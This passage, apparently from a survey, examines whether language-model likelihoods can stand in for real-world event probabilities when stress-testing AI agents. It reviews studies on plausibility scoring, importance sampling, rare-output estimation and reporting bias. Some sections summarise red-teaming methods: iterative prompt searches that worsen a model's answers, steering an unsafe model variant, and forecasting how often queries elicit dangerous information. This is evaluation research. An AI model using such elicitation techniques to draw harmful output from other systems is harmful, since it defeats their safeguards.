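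Scenarios are many sentences long, and an event that is odd in isolation may make sense in context. Kauf and colleagues' second experiment used 100 short stories from a study of human readers. "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" is strange after "Anna was definitely a very cute child", but it makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." A model passes the context-sensitivity test if it gives the sentence a higher probability after the Halloween line than after the Anna line.

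The six models passed 90% to 99% of the stories when the team compared the probability of the critical word alone ("beak"), but only 76% to 84% when it compared the probability of the whole sentence.

The gap arises because a language model conditions each word on all the preceding text, including the surprising word. Once "beak" has appeared, a bright yellow tail is no longer strange, whatever came before. Some models even gave the later words a higher probability in the story that made no sense. In an invented example, "beak" scores −3 nats after the costume and −8 after the cute child, and the remaining words score −14 and −10. The stories differ by 5 nats on "beak" but by only 1 in total (−17 and −18). If the remaining words of the senseless story had scored −8 instead of −10, its total would have been higher than the other story's.

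The same thing can happen in the market of buying agents. If a supplier's warehouse burns down on Tuesday and the same warehouse ships a rush order on Wednesday, the model should assign Wednesday's notice a low likelihood. But by Thursday the shipment is part of the history, and every later message that treats it as real is ordinary text. The longer the run continues, the more later text there is that can obscure the contradiction.

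Averaging over tokens makes this worse. A 5-nat surprise in a 200-token scenario changes the average by 0.025 nats per token. With ASTPrompter's weight of 0.25 on log-perplexity, that would move the reward by about 0.006, far less than small changes in the safety score would. A tester can avoid much of the problem by scoring only the words that differ between two scenarios, but freely written scenarios have no marked slot showing where those words are.

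### Words that belong together

Likelihood can misrank even a matched pair when the impossible event uses words that suit the topic. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared sentences such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", which is odd but possible, with "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", which is impossible. The study tested 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. In the hardest comparisons, where the impossible ending was related to the topic and the possible one was not, every model scored at or below chance. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones.

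This is the strongest evidence against trusting minimal pairs on their own, because these sentences differ by only one word. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately chose difficult sentences, and ordinary pairs are easier. But an AST search also looks for texts with unusually high scores, so it could find many more such cases than a random sample would.

The models' internal activations seem to distinguish categories such as probable and impossible better than their output probabilities do. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran sentence pairs from the *Shades of Zero* set through language models and recorded the activations at each sentence's final full stop. For each pair of categories, they averaged the differences in activations to get a direction in the model's activation space. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence lay further along that direction.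 In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this method matched or beat sentence probability on three other datasets, including the English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used. It was less reliable in smaller models.

A tester with access to a model's weights could use such a direction to filter out impossible scenarios. But the direction's output is a position along a line rather than a probability, so AST could not sum it over the steps of a path.

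### Asking the model instead

Another option is to ask the model which scenario is more plausible. A question can name plausibility explicitly, so the answer might depend less on word frequency and style. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared asking the model with reading its probabilities directly, using three models from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The plausibility test had 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Across all the experiments, which also covered grammar and word prediction, reading the probabilities nearly always worked best. On the plausibility pairs, though, the two strongest OpenAI models did relatively well with one wording of the question.

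Hu and Levy had asked which word was likely to come next. Kauf and colleagues asked about plausibility itself, in four ways, and got very uneven answers. On the pairs with two people swapped, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored as follows:

- 0.84 when it chose the more plausible of two sentences;
- 0.50 when it judged one sentence at a time after reading a definition of plausibility;
- 0.61 when it rated each sentence from 1 to 7;
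- 0.46 when it answered a plain yes-or-no question, for which guessing would score 0.25.

The first figure is higher than the score from the same model's log-probabilities (0.73) and roughly equal to the score from the base model's (0.82). But Falcon and MPT scored at chance with every question, so a tester who relied on one wording could get a good ranking from one model and one no better than chance from another.

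*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compares log-probabilities with direct questions on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, using 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Log-probabilities were more accurate for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and direct questions were more accurate for the rest. The two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. Asking a model for its judgement is therefore a separate measurement, and it can't replace log-probabilities that the tester can't access.

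Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests one reason why asking a model a question can work better than comparing log-probabilities. He tested 17 instruction-tuned models with up to 35 billion parameters on sentences that stress a word with capitals, bold or italics. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the answer should stress "senator", not "book". Log-probabilities beat chance in every model, but the best result, 95.3%, came from asking the largest Gemma 4 model to choose between the two sentences. Pasternak argues that models seldom write such markings unprompted, so both sentences get low probabilities that are hard to compare, while a question puts both sentences in the input. When he replaced the markings with random symbols, log-probability accuracy fell further than forced-choice accuracy. Asking about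 one sentence at a time again worked poorly.

Scenario texts are often just as unusual for a chat model, which rarely announces a warehouse fire unless asked to. So asking a large model which of two such notices is likelier may well work better than comparing their probabilities. But Song and colleagues tested grammar and word prediction, and Pasternak tested stress, so neither result shows whether this holds for unlikely events. Testers have to ask when they can't access a model's probabilities directly. *CxMP*, a 2026 benchmark of sentence pairs, scores most models by probability but asks chat models such as GPT-5 which sentence is likelier, because their probabilities weren't directly accessible.

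Even a perfectly reliable answer would give AST only an ordering, the same limit that applies to realism ratings.

### Which comparisons the market allows

Under the middle view, a tester of the buying agents can compare the likelihoods of scenarios that differ only in one slot of a template, such as "A ___ has closed our largest supplier's warehouse."

| Comparison | Does the view allow it? |
|---|---|
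| "A fire" against "a meteorite" in the template | Yes, with a base model and a score for the slot |
| "The supplier will ration the buyer" against the reverse | Only with a second check, since swapped roles are the weak case |
| The fire notice against a port-delay notice in different words | No, the wording differs throughout |
| The fire notice against the persona of a hoarding buyer | No, the two are different kinds of text |
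| The fire notice against a day with no notice | No, an empty day has no text to score |
| The fire notice alone against three milder notices | No, the paths have different texts and lengths |

Some whole paths can still be compared. If two runs use the same templates on the same days, and the first run has the more likely filler in every slot, the first run is more likely. If each run has the more likely filler on a different day, the ordering alone can't determine which run is more likely, because that depends on how much more likely each filler is.

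This is enough for a useful second stage after a search. If the search finds that a meteorite strike on the warehouse doubles the price, the tester can try "a fire", "a flood" and "a strike" in the same slot, rerun the market with each, and keep the likeliest cause that still produces the failure. The tester cannot use the ranking to judge whether the warehouse fire is a likelier route to a doubled price than the three milder notices, because that comparison requires figures for how often each event happens.

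## The view that probabilities must come from records of the world

On the most sceptical view, only records of the world can show how often a warehouse fire or a port delay happens. Any error in those frequencies directly affects the estimated failure rate. If a language model gives a fire a probability of 1 in 100 per trading day and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimated failure rate due to fires will be ten times too high, however many simulations the tester runs.

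O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) make this argument about self-driving cars in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They hold that a crash probability is meaningful only to the extent that a tester can estimate how other drivers behave and what road conditions occur. They object that falsification loses the link to how likely a crash is. Road testing keeps that link, but they cite a study estimating that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions. They do not discuss language models, so applying their argument to generated text is an inference.

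### Fitting a disturbance model to traffic records

The ACAS X tests took their probabilities from radar tracks, and O'Kelly and colleagues took theirs from NGSim, a public set of highway videos from the US Department of Transportation. They used imitation learning, which trains a program to copy recorded behaviour. One neural network drives while a second is trained to distinguish its driving from the recorded driving, and training continues until the second often fails. The team trained several such drivers and fitted a bell-curve distribution over the 404 weights in the network's final layer. Each simulated run draws new weights from this distribution, which produces a slightly different driver.

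The simulation put the car under test among five other vehicles on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other, fell below a threshold. Even here, the team assumed the distributions of starting positions, angles and speeds instead of taking them from records. The starting speeds were between 10 and 20 metres per second.

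Dangerous runs were rare, so the team used the cross-entropy method to build a proposal distribution that produced more of them. The method simulates a batch of runs, finds the most dangerous 1%, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. Under the final distribution, other vehicles boxed in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The team then used importance weights to convert the results to rates under the original traffic model. The first test used a car that steers mainly by lidar, a laser-based range sensor.

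| Method | Runs | Dangerous runs per million, threshold 0.14 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Ordinary sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |

At the stricter threshold, importance sampling was as precise as ordinary sampling with about two and a half times as many runs. At the looser threshold, it was no more precise than ordinary sampling. This comparison counts only 100,000 runs for importance sampling and excludes the 500,000 used to learn its proposal. Ordinary sampling with all 600,000 would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at the stricter threshold, half that of importance sampling. The saving is clearer in a second test, on a car that steers by camera, where learning the proposal took only 20,000 runs. A further 50,000 runs gave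 an estimate of 59 ± 18 dangerous runs per million at the strictest threshold, compared with 113 ± 46 from 50,000 ordinary runs.

### The language model as a proposal distribution

The sceptical view still leaves a language model something to do. It can propose disturbances while records supply their probabilities. Let *p(x)* be the probability of disturbance *x* in the world, *q(x)* the probability that the tester's generator produces it, and *f(x)* equal to 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* gives

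$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, f(x)$$

The last sum is an average over draws from *q*. A tester can therefore draw *n* disturbances from the generator, simulate each one, and estimate the failure rate as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\, \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The estimate is right on average as long as *q(x)* is above zero for every disturbance that can both happen and cause a failure. If the system responds at random, *f* is the outcome of each run.

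Suppose that, in the records, a fire hits the largest supplier on one trading day in 1,000, so *p* is 0.001. The tester has a language model open each simulated run with one word, "fire" or "quiet", and the model gives "fire" a probability of 0.2. Out of 100 runs, about 20 start with a fire. The price doubles in 10 of them and in none of the quiet runs. Each of these 10 failures has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, so the estimated probability of failure is 10 × 0.005 ÷ 100 = 0.0005, or one trading day in 2,000. This matches a direct calculation, since fires happen on 0.1% of days and about half of them double the price.

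A probability of 0.2 is far too high as a forecast of warehouse fires, but it is the exact value of *q* because the program draws "fire" with that probability. A tester who left out the weights would report a failure rate of 10%, which is 200 times too high.

Real notices are whole sentences, and no record gives the probability of one exact wording. The wording cancels if the tester draws in two stages. The program first picks an event *e* with probability *q(e)*, and the language model then writes a notice *w* with probability *r(w | e)*. If real notices of that event are worded much as the model words them, the weight is

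$$\frac{p(e)\, r(w \mid e)}{q(e)\, r(w \mid e)} = \frac{p(e)}{q(e)}$$

The sentence's own likelihood, on which the first view depends, drops out of the calculation. The assumption about wording remains, and it matters if the buying agents react to tone as well as to news. If the model writes notices freely, without an event being chosen first, the tester needs the total probability of every text that reports a fire. The practical way to estimate this is to count how often the model writes such a text.

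### When the weights break down

The driving study may contain an example of under-coverage, in which a proposal seldom produces some kind of failure and the estimate usually comes out too low. Across two tests, O'Kelly and colleagues made eight comparisons between importance sampling and ordinary sampling with at least as many runs. Importance sampling gave the lower estimate in seven. This is weak evidence because the comparisons overlap: a run below a strict threshold is also below a loose one. But a proposal that had learned to box the car in, and seldom produced other kinds of failure, would give the same pattern.

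Length is a worse problem for text because a text's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small variations multiply. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, then by a standard approximation 1,000 texts of 20 tokens carry as much information as about seven equally weighted draws. With texts of 100 tokens, the tester would need about 70 billion to match one equally weighted draw. O'Kelly and colleagues had the same problem with about 500 random quantities per run. They kept the importance weights stable by letting the proposal move only slightly, with the average of each of the 404 network weights staying within 0.01 of its original value.

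*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a remedy for generated text. It estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question, so *p* is the model's own distribution. The proposal, *q*, is an unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting its internal activations. One of the paper's techniques draws only the first few tokens from the unsafe version and the rest from the original model. After those first tokens, *p* and *q* are the same and every ratio is 1, so only the opening contributes to the weight. A tester could do the same with scenarios by steering only the first sentence of a notice.

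No sampling method can make up for poor records. If the fire rate is estimated from a single fire in 1,000 days, its 95% confidence interval runs from about one fire in 40,000 days to one in 180. The estimate of one price run in 2,000 days then has an interval from about one in 80,000 to one in 360, and more simulation will not narrow it.

### Rare outputs under a stated input distribution

RareTrap measures its rates against a stated distribution of prompts, and earlier work on rare outputs did the same. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or Python tokens weighted by their frequency in code, and estimates how often an input from each makes a small model choose a particular next token. Each input token is drawn independently, so a tester can compute *p(x)* exactly by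 multiplying the token probabilities.

The target events had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton found the true values by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Their importance-sampling methods use gradients to learn which input tokens make the target event more likely, then draw those tokens more often. These methods did better than what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and estimates the event's probability from the distribution's tail.

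That ranking depends on a correction that the team fitted to each method's outputs using the true probabilities, because the raw estimates were often exactly zero and its error measure could not handle zeros. A tester in the field doesn't have the true probabilities and so could not fit this correction. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the methods on the same benchmark with an error measure that accepts zeros. They found that importance sampling estimates frequently collapsed to zero for the rarest events, which a reader of a safety report could mistake for evidence of safety.

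Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, six stages that each pass one candidate in ten give a probability of one in a million. The method searches the model's activations rather than texts, so it doesn't need input probabilities, but it does need a distribution fitted to the activations. Parulekar and Liu trace some of its worst underestimates to the tail of that distribution. Their method led or nearly tied when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted far more heavily.

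Wu and Hilton note that any technique for finding failing prompts can become an estimator if the tester can compute the ratios of *p* to *q*. Many prompt searches don't allow this. In Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*, a language model rewrites a question over several rounds, guided by a judge's score of the last answer, and the program keeps the prompt with the worst answer. In the main setting, the average severity score for unsupported additions rose from 25 to 82 out of 100. Because each rewrite depends on earlier answers and only the worst prompt is kept, the final prompt's probability under the search is hard to calculate. The method also has no target distribution. The team accordingly says that its scores describe failures under the search, not how common hallucination is in ordinary use.

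Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate rates at the scale of real use differently. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows some bad behaviour, and extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. The negative logarithm of the largest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.001 and the worst of 1,000 has 0.01, the factor is two thirds, and the method would predict about 0.046 for the worst of 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst of 100,000.

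The forecasts were fairly good. In one setting the team predicted the risk among 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, and 86% of its forecasts for misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true value. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. In the misuse experiments, a language model wrote both sets from the same instruction to elicit dangerous information. The results therefore support extrapolating from few queries to many, but they don't show whether people's queries resemble the model's. Jones and colleagues suggest using data from a beta test as a partial fix, but note that it would not cover changes over time.

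### Testing a planner with written rules

A tester can also avoid a language model's likelihood by writing the disturbances as rules. Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, apply AST to language models that choose driving manoeuvres from a written description of the road. Their generator can do nine things to the description or its accompanying instructions:

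- set a cautious or an aggressive driving style (two actions);
- remove position, speed, acceleration or lane data (four actions);
- remove the worked examples;
- add noise to the sensor readings;
- shuffle the order of the details.

At least one kind of sensor data must remain, which leaves 15 sensor combinations. Two driving styles and three on-off choices give a total of 2 × 15 × 8, or 240 settings. At each setting it visits, the program samples five decisions from the planner and scores how much they disagree or, in another version, how badly they would work out on the road. The adversary's reward at each step is the change in that score, so the rewards along a path add up to the score at its end.

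This reward has no probability term. By the definitions in Corso and colleagues' survey, the search is closer to falsification than to most-likely failure analysis, although the paper calls it AST. The reward treats the loss of any sensor alike, and the paper suggests adding a penalty for failures that seldom happen. Within those limits, the search works well. Searches that visited only about 60 of the 240 settings found roughly the same share of unstable ones (43% to 45%, averaged over three models) as a search of the whole space. Results varied more between models than between searches, with about 60% of settings unstable for a small Llama model and 24% for a Qwen model.

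Disturbances defined by a short list of rules are also the easiest to weight from records. If, according to maintenance logs, lane data goes missing once in 100 readings and position data once in 10,000, the log-probabilities of these failures are −4.6 and −9.2, and a tester can put those values directly into the reward. No comparable records exist for a persona, so the sceptical view suits sensor failures better than conversation.

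### Events that nobody has recorded

An obvious objection to this view is that the interesting scenarios have no records. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) encountered this problem in ordinary highway traffic. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, they argue that a probability model covering every agent may be infeasible when the actions are discrete choices and the agents react to one another. In their test, the adversary picked one of five manoeuvres for each of the eight nearest vehicles, giving 390,625 possible combinations at every step.

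One study replaced most of the likelihood's role in the reward with a score from a neural network trained on human labels. Volunteers or experts only have to label simulation states as dangerous or safe, without estimating any frequencies. In one of two test configurations, the median share of unsafe moments in the failures found was 32%, compared with 21% for a search guided by the distance to the car ahead. But the search now favours dangerous failures, so an engineer can no longer assume that the failures it finds are the likely ones.

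Another substitute for recorded probabilities is the severity of a failure's consequences. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) scores 70 airline customer-service scenarios from 1 for a simple lookup to 5 for an irreversible action, and allocates a limited number of trials to scenarios where serious failures seem likely. In a replay of recorded trials, the method found 86% of the achievable impact-weighted failures with 50 trials, compared with 25% for an even spread. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but it doesn't yield a failure rate because the weights don't depend on how often customers make each request.

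Records also describe the world before the system under test was introduced. O'Kelly and colleagues concede that their highway data doesn't show how people drive around autonomous vehicles. The problem is worse in a market of buying agents. Fire records will probably stay valid when software does the purchasing, but records of how often competitors order early may not, because those competitors may soon be running agents too.

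The lack of a record does not make a language model's number any better, but some results do not need a record. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method still finds dangerous scenarios when its traffic model is wrong. The chance of failure once a disturbance has happened does not involve *p*, and in the market example it is about one half for a fire. If the company can tolerate one price run in 10,000 trading days, fires at its main supplier must happen less than once in 5,000 days, and a manager can judge whether that is plausible without an exact rate.

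## Whether likely text describes a likely event

A stress test needs the probabilities of events, but a language model gives probabilities to texts. The two can differ because people can describe one event in many ways, longer texts get lower probabilities, and people write about some events far more often than others. Whether a language model's likelihood can serve as a disturbance model depends largely on how well a tester can correct for these effects.

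### One event, many wordings

Suppose suppliers always announce port delays with the same stock phrase, and the model gives that phrase a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup>. Suppose they might announce a fire in any of 1,000 wordings, each with a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>. The model's total probability for a fire notice is then 10<sup>−5</sup>, ten times its probability for a port delay. But an AST search scores one text at a time, and each fire notice is 100 times less probable than the stock phrase, so the search would report the port delay as the more likely event.

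Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so different wordings of the same idea compete for a fixed total. When they asked which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada", but preferred "Canada" to "U.S. of A." As reasons for a bar closing, "it was 3 AM" scored about −16 nats and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, a 55-fold difference in probability between nearly identical explanations. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) found that likelihood scores carried over well from active to passive sentences, but less well between synonymous ones such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer".

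To correct for wording, Holtzman and colleagues divide a text's probability in its context by its probability after a short neutral prompt. In the bar example, the neutral prompt is the word "because". An unusual wording lowers both probabilities, so most of its effect cancels. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, this score was the best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of the multiple-choice datasets. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33% to 58%.

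The division also removes the event's base rate, which a stress test needs. Suppose port delays happen on one day in 20 whatever the weather, while fires happen on one day in 1,000 normally and one day in 250 during a heatwave. Even if the model knew these rates exactly, the neutral-context score in a heatwave would be 4 for a fire and 1 for a port delay. The fire would rank first, although the port delay is 12.5 times as likely. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) notes the same flaw in question answering, where the score penalizes answers that fit many questions. The paper also points out that the scores can exceed 1 and so are not probabilities.

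Wiegreffe and colleagues show that competing wordings cannot change which answer ranks first if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.1 is left over. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for that idea would be only 0.45. Freely written notices fall far short of this condition because almost all the probability lies on texts that the tester has not listed.

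A tester can get much closer to the likelihood of an event, rather than of one wording, by listing the possible events in the prompt and having the model choose one. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the answer choices and two worked examples, competing wordings could have changed the prediction on no more than 5% of questions. For some models trained only to predict text, listing the choices lowered accuracy. The list can include "nothing happens", so that the model also scores the case with no disturbance. But the tester has to think of every event beforehand, which gives up the main advantage of a language model over a hand-built list. The resulting score also reflects only how the model answers a multiple-choice question, and it may be far from the real frequency of an event such as a fire.

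### Grouping texts by meaning

Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that report the same event keeps the open-endedness. Research on detecting made-up answers has a method for this. The method in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) samples several answers from a model, groups those that mean the same thing, and sums the probabilities within each group. It then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the probability is spread. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer.

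Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, with ten sampled answers per question, entropy over meanings predicted wrong answers with a score of 0.790, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691. This is good evidence that grouping answers by meaning removes variation due to wording. The experiment did not test whether each group's probability was accurate, and a stress test would need accurate probabilities.

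Ten samples are far too few for rare events. If the model writes a fire notice with a probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>, a tester would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Importance sampling could reduce that number. The tester could also have a model paraphrase one fire notice many times and add up the probabilities of the distinct results. That sum is a lower bound on the event's total probability, so it can show that the event is more likely than its most probable wording suggests. In the example above, the tester would have to find more than 100 of the 1,000 fire wordings before their combined probability exceeded that of the stock phrase.

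The tester must also decide which texts describe the same event. Farquhar and colleagues report that, for a question about the launch of a television service, their method separated answers that gave the exact date from answers that gave only the year, and so wrongly treated the model as uncertain. Notices raise the same problem. "A fire has closed the warehouse for two weeks" entails "A fire has closed the warehouse", but not the reverse, so a test that requires entailment in both directions puts them in different groups. A tester who wants the probability that a fire closes the warehouse for any length of time should count every text that entails the shorter notice. Broad categories will then score higher than narrow ones, and the choice of categories will affect which failure looks most likely, so the tester should fix the categories before the search begins.

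Judgements of entailment can also be wrong. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that language models judge entailment more accurately when the sentences fit a word-frequency pattern, and less accurately when the pattern is weak or reversed. Grouping may therefore bring back some of the dependence on wording it is meant to remove. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) has a language model judge pairs of texts and relies on spectral clustering, which forms groups from pairwise similarities, to remove the errors. This should work well for scattered mistakes, but less well for mistakes that consistently favour common words.

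Personas are harder still, because each contains many claims, and two personas may share some and differ on others. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and grouped the model's answers to each question. This measures the uncertainty of each claim but does not give a probability for the whole persona, since a buyer's job, age and habits are not independent.

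### Length, detail and padding

If a 20-token notice has an average log-probability of −2.0 nats per token and a 60-token notice averages −1.5, their totals are −40 and −90 nats. The short notice is therefore *e*<sup>50</sup> times more likely under the model, even though the long notice ranks higher by the per-token average, which perplexity uses.

Which ranking makes more sense depends on what the extra words do. If they add detail, the longer notice should score lower. "An electrical fire has closed our largest supplier's warehouse for two weeks" is a special case of "A fire has closed our largest supplier's warehouse", so it can't be more probable. Adding words to the end of a text never raises its total log-likelihood. It can raise the average if the words are predictable, so ranking by the average may put the special case above the general one.

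Some words in a notice add nothing to the event it describes but still change the notice's likelihood. Suppose a supplier's notice of a fire opens with a twelve-token apology to customers, at −1 nat per token. The apology lowers the total log-likelihood by 12 nats, which makes the notice about 160,000 times less likely, although the fire is the same. Averaging over tokens has the opposite problem, because boilerplate can raise the score. A notice of ten tokens at −3 nats each averages −3, and adding 20 tokens of boilerplate at −0.5 raises the average to −1.33. A search that maximises the average can therefore improve its score by padding its notices.

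Holtzman and colleagues found that neither the total nor the average score was consistently more accurate. With the largest GPT-3, the average reached 77% and the total 58% on a test of choosing the natural continuation of a passage, but on easy science exam questions the total reached 74% and the average 67%. They suggest that averaging may help because models give irrelevant tokens a little too much probability at every step, which lowers the scores of long texts most, or because a text's length roughly tracks how rare its words are. Both explanations concern the scoring of strings, and neither would help a tester separate detail from padding.

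A tester can avoid some of the padding problem by scoring only the opening of a notice. The product of the opening's token probabilities, without the end-of-text marker, is the probability that a text begins with those words, so it already includes every longer notice with the same opening. This does not help with padding at the start. Rewriting every notice as a short record with fixed fields, such as event, place and duration, removes padding throughout, so any extra length comes from extra detail. But the score is then the probability of an unusual kind of document, and the model's training data may contain few like it.

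Length distorts comparisons between whole paths most of all. Suppose that a port delay, a small price rise and word of a competitor ordering early occur independently, the first on one day in 20 and the other two on one day in five each. The chance of all three on successive days, in that order, is one in 500, twice the chance of a fire on a given day. If each notice has 15 tokens at −2 nats each, the fire path totals −30 nats and the path with three notices totals −90. The total makes the fire path look likelier by a factor of *e*<sup>60</sup>, and the average per token scores the two paths equally, although the path with three notices is twice as likely.

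### What people choose to write about

Even if a tester could add up every wording and ignore padding, the result would be the probability that someone writes about an event. Gordon and Van Durme called the difference between this and how often the event happens "reporting bias" in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 4.7 times as often as "hugged", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". They also compared the number of crashes in the United States in 2006 with mentions of each kind of crash:

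| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

Cars crashed about 52,000 times as often as planes, but the text mentions car crashes only about three times as often. On the log scale that AST uses, the true gap is 10.9 nats and the gap in the text is 1.1. The text also mentions plane crashes more often than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes are more common. The mentions come from many years and countries, and the count covers only "crash" and "accident", so it probably misses some car crashes described with words such as "collision". These problems are small compared with the difference between a ratio of 52,000 and a ratio of three.

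A single correction factor can't fix this, because the bias depends on more than how rare an event is. Gordon and Van Durme argue that people tend to leave out what readers expect, but include what they care about even when it is unsurprising. People also leave out unusual facts that are trivial, and the pattern varies with the kind of writing. In the market of buying agents, a warehouse fire is rare and important, so it would get heavy coverage. A mislabelled pallet may also be rare, but hardly anyone outside the warehouse would write about it.

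Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for knowledge that writers imply rather than state. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Such sentences could help a tester learn what usually follows a fire, but they give little evidence of how often fires happen.

### Larger models and reporting bias

Several teams have used questions about colour to test whether language models overcome reporting bias. Writers take it for granted that bananas are yellow, and Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google Books. They collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 objects and tested models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For objects with one typical colour, the best version of each of three models picked the right colour 34% to 43% of the time.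 Choosing the colour that appears most often with the object in Google Books was right 44% of the time.

Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with larger models. On the same one-colour objects, with five examples in the prompt, accuracy rose from 20% for the smallest GPT-3 to 82% for the largest. The largest models' answers were also closer to human judgements than to counts from Google Books.

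This is strong evidence that a large model can identify the typical case when a prompt asks for it, as Liu and colleagues' prompt did by asking what colour "most" bananas are known to have. The likelihood a model assigns to ordinary text is a different quantity. A model that predicts books well should still assign a higher likelihood to "green banana" than to "yellow banana", because "green banana" appears more often in books. A larger model could therefore answer direct questions better while the likelihoods that AST would use remain just as biased.

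Rare events may be even harder to estimate. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models estimated common but seldom-mentioned events better than their training text would suggest, but overestimated very rare ones. Those models were small by current standards. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026), which studies how models describe their own internal representations, found that training frequency still predicted colour errors in four newer models with one to eight billion parameters. A one-standard-deviation increase in the frequency gap between colours multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 5.7 to 9.3, although frequency alone predicted individual errors only weakly.

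Colour may also be an easy case. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that models can learn colours from other uses of the same word, since black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour. They studied position, number, time and negation, which people tend to leave out of image captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion use negation to describe the image. Models that read images and text did badly on all four, and open-source models averaged 54 points below people. Extrapolating from models of different sizes, they concluded that a larger model or more data would not close the gap at any practical scale, because the habits that lead people to omit things do not change with scale.

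A quiet trading day resembles the negation case that Kamath and colleagues studied, because nobody reports that a warehouse is undamaged. They found that instructions to annotators could bring out the missing information, and that training on the resulting captions improved the models. The market equivalent would be to have purchasing staff log every day, including the uneventful ones. Those logs would also supply the frequencies that the sceptical view requires.

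Neutral-context scoring becomes more useful once a tester knows how often events occur overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an event in a given state is its overall probability multiplied by the factor by which that state raises or lowers it. The score estimates that factor. If records show one fire in 1,000 days, and fire notices are four times as likely after news of a heatwave as after a neutral opening, the estimated rate during a heatwave is one fire in 250 days. Over-reporting of fires cancels out if it is equally strong in both contexts, but not if reporting changes with the state, as when newspapers cover small fires more closely after a large one.

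## What a search for the highest likelihood finds

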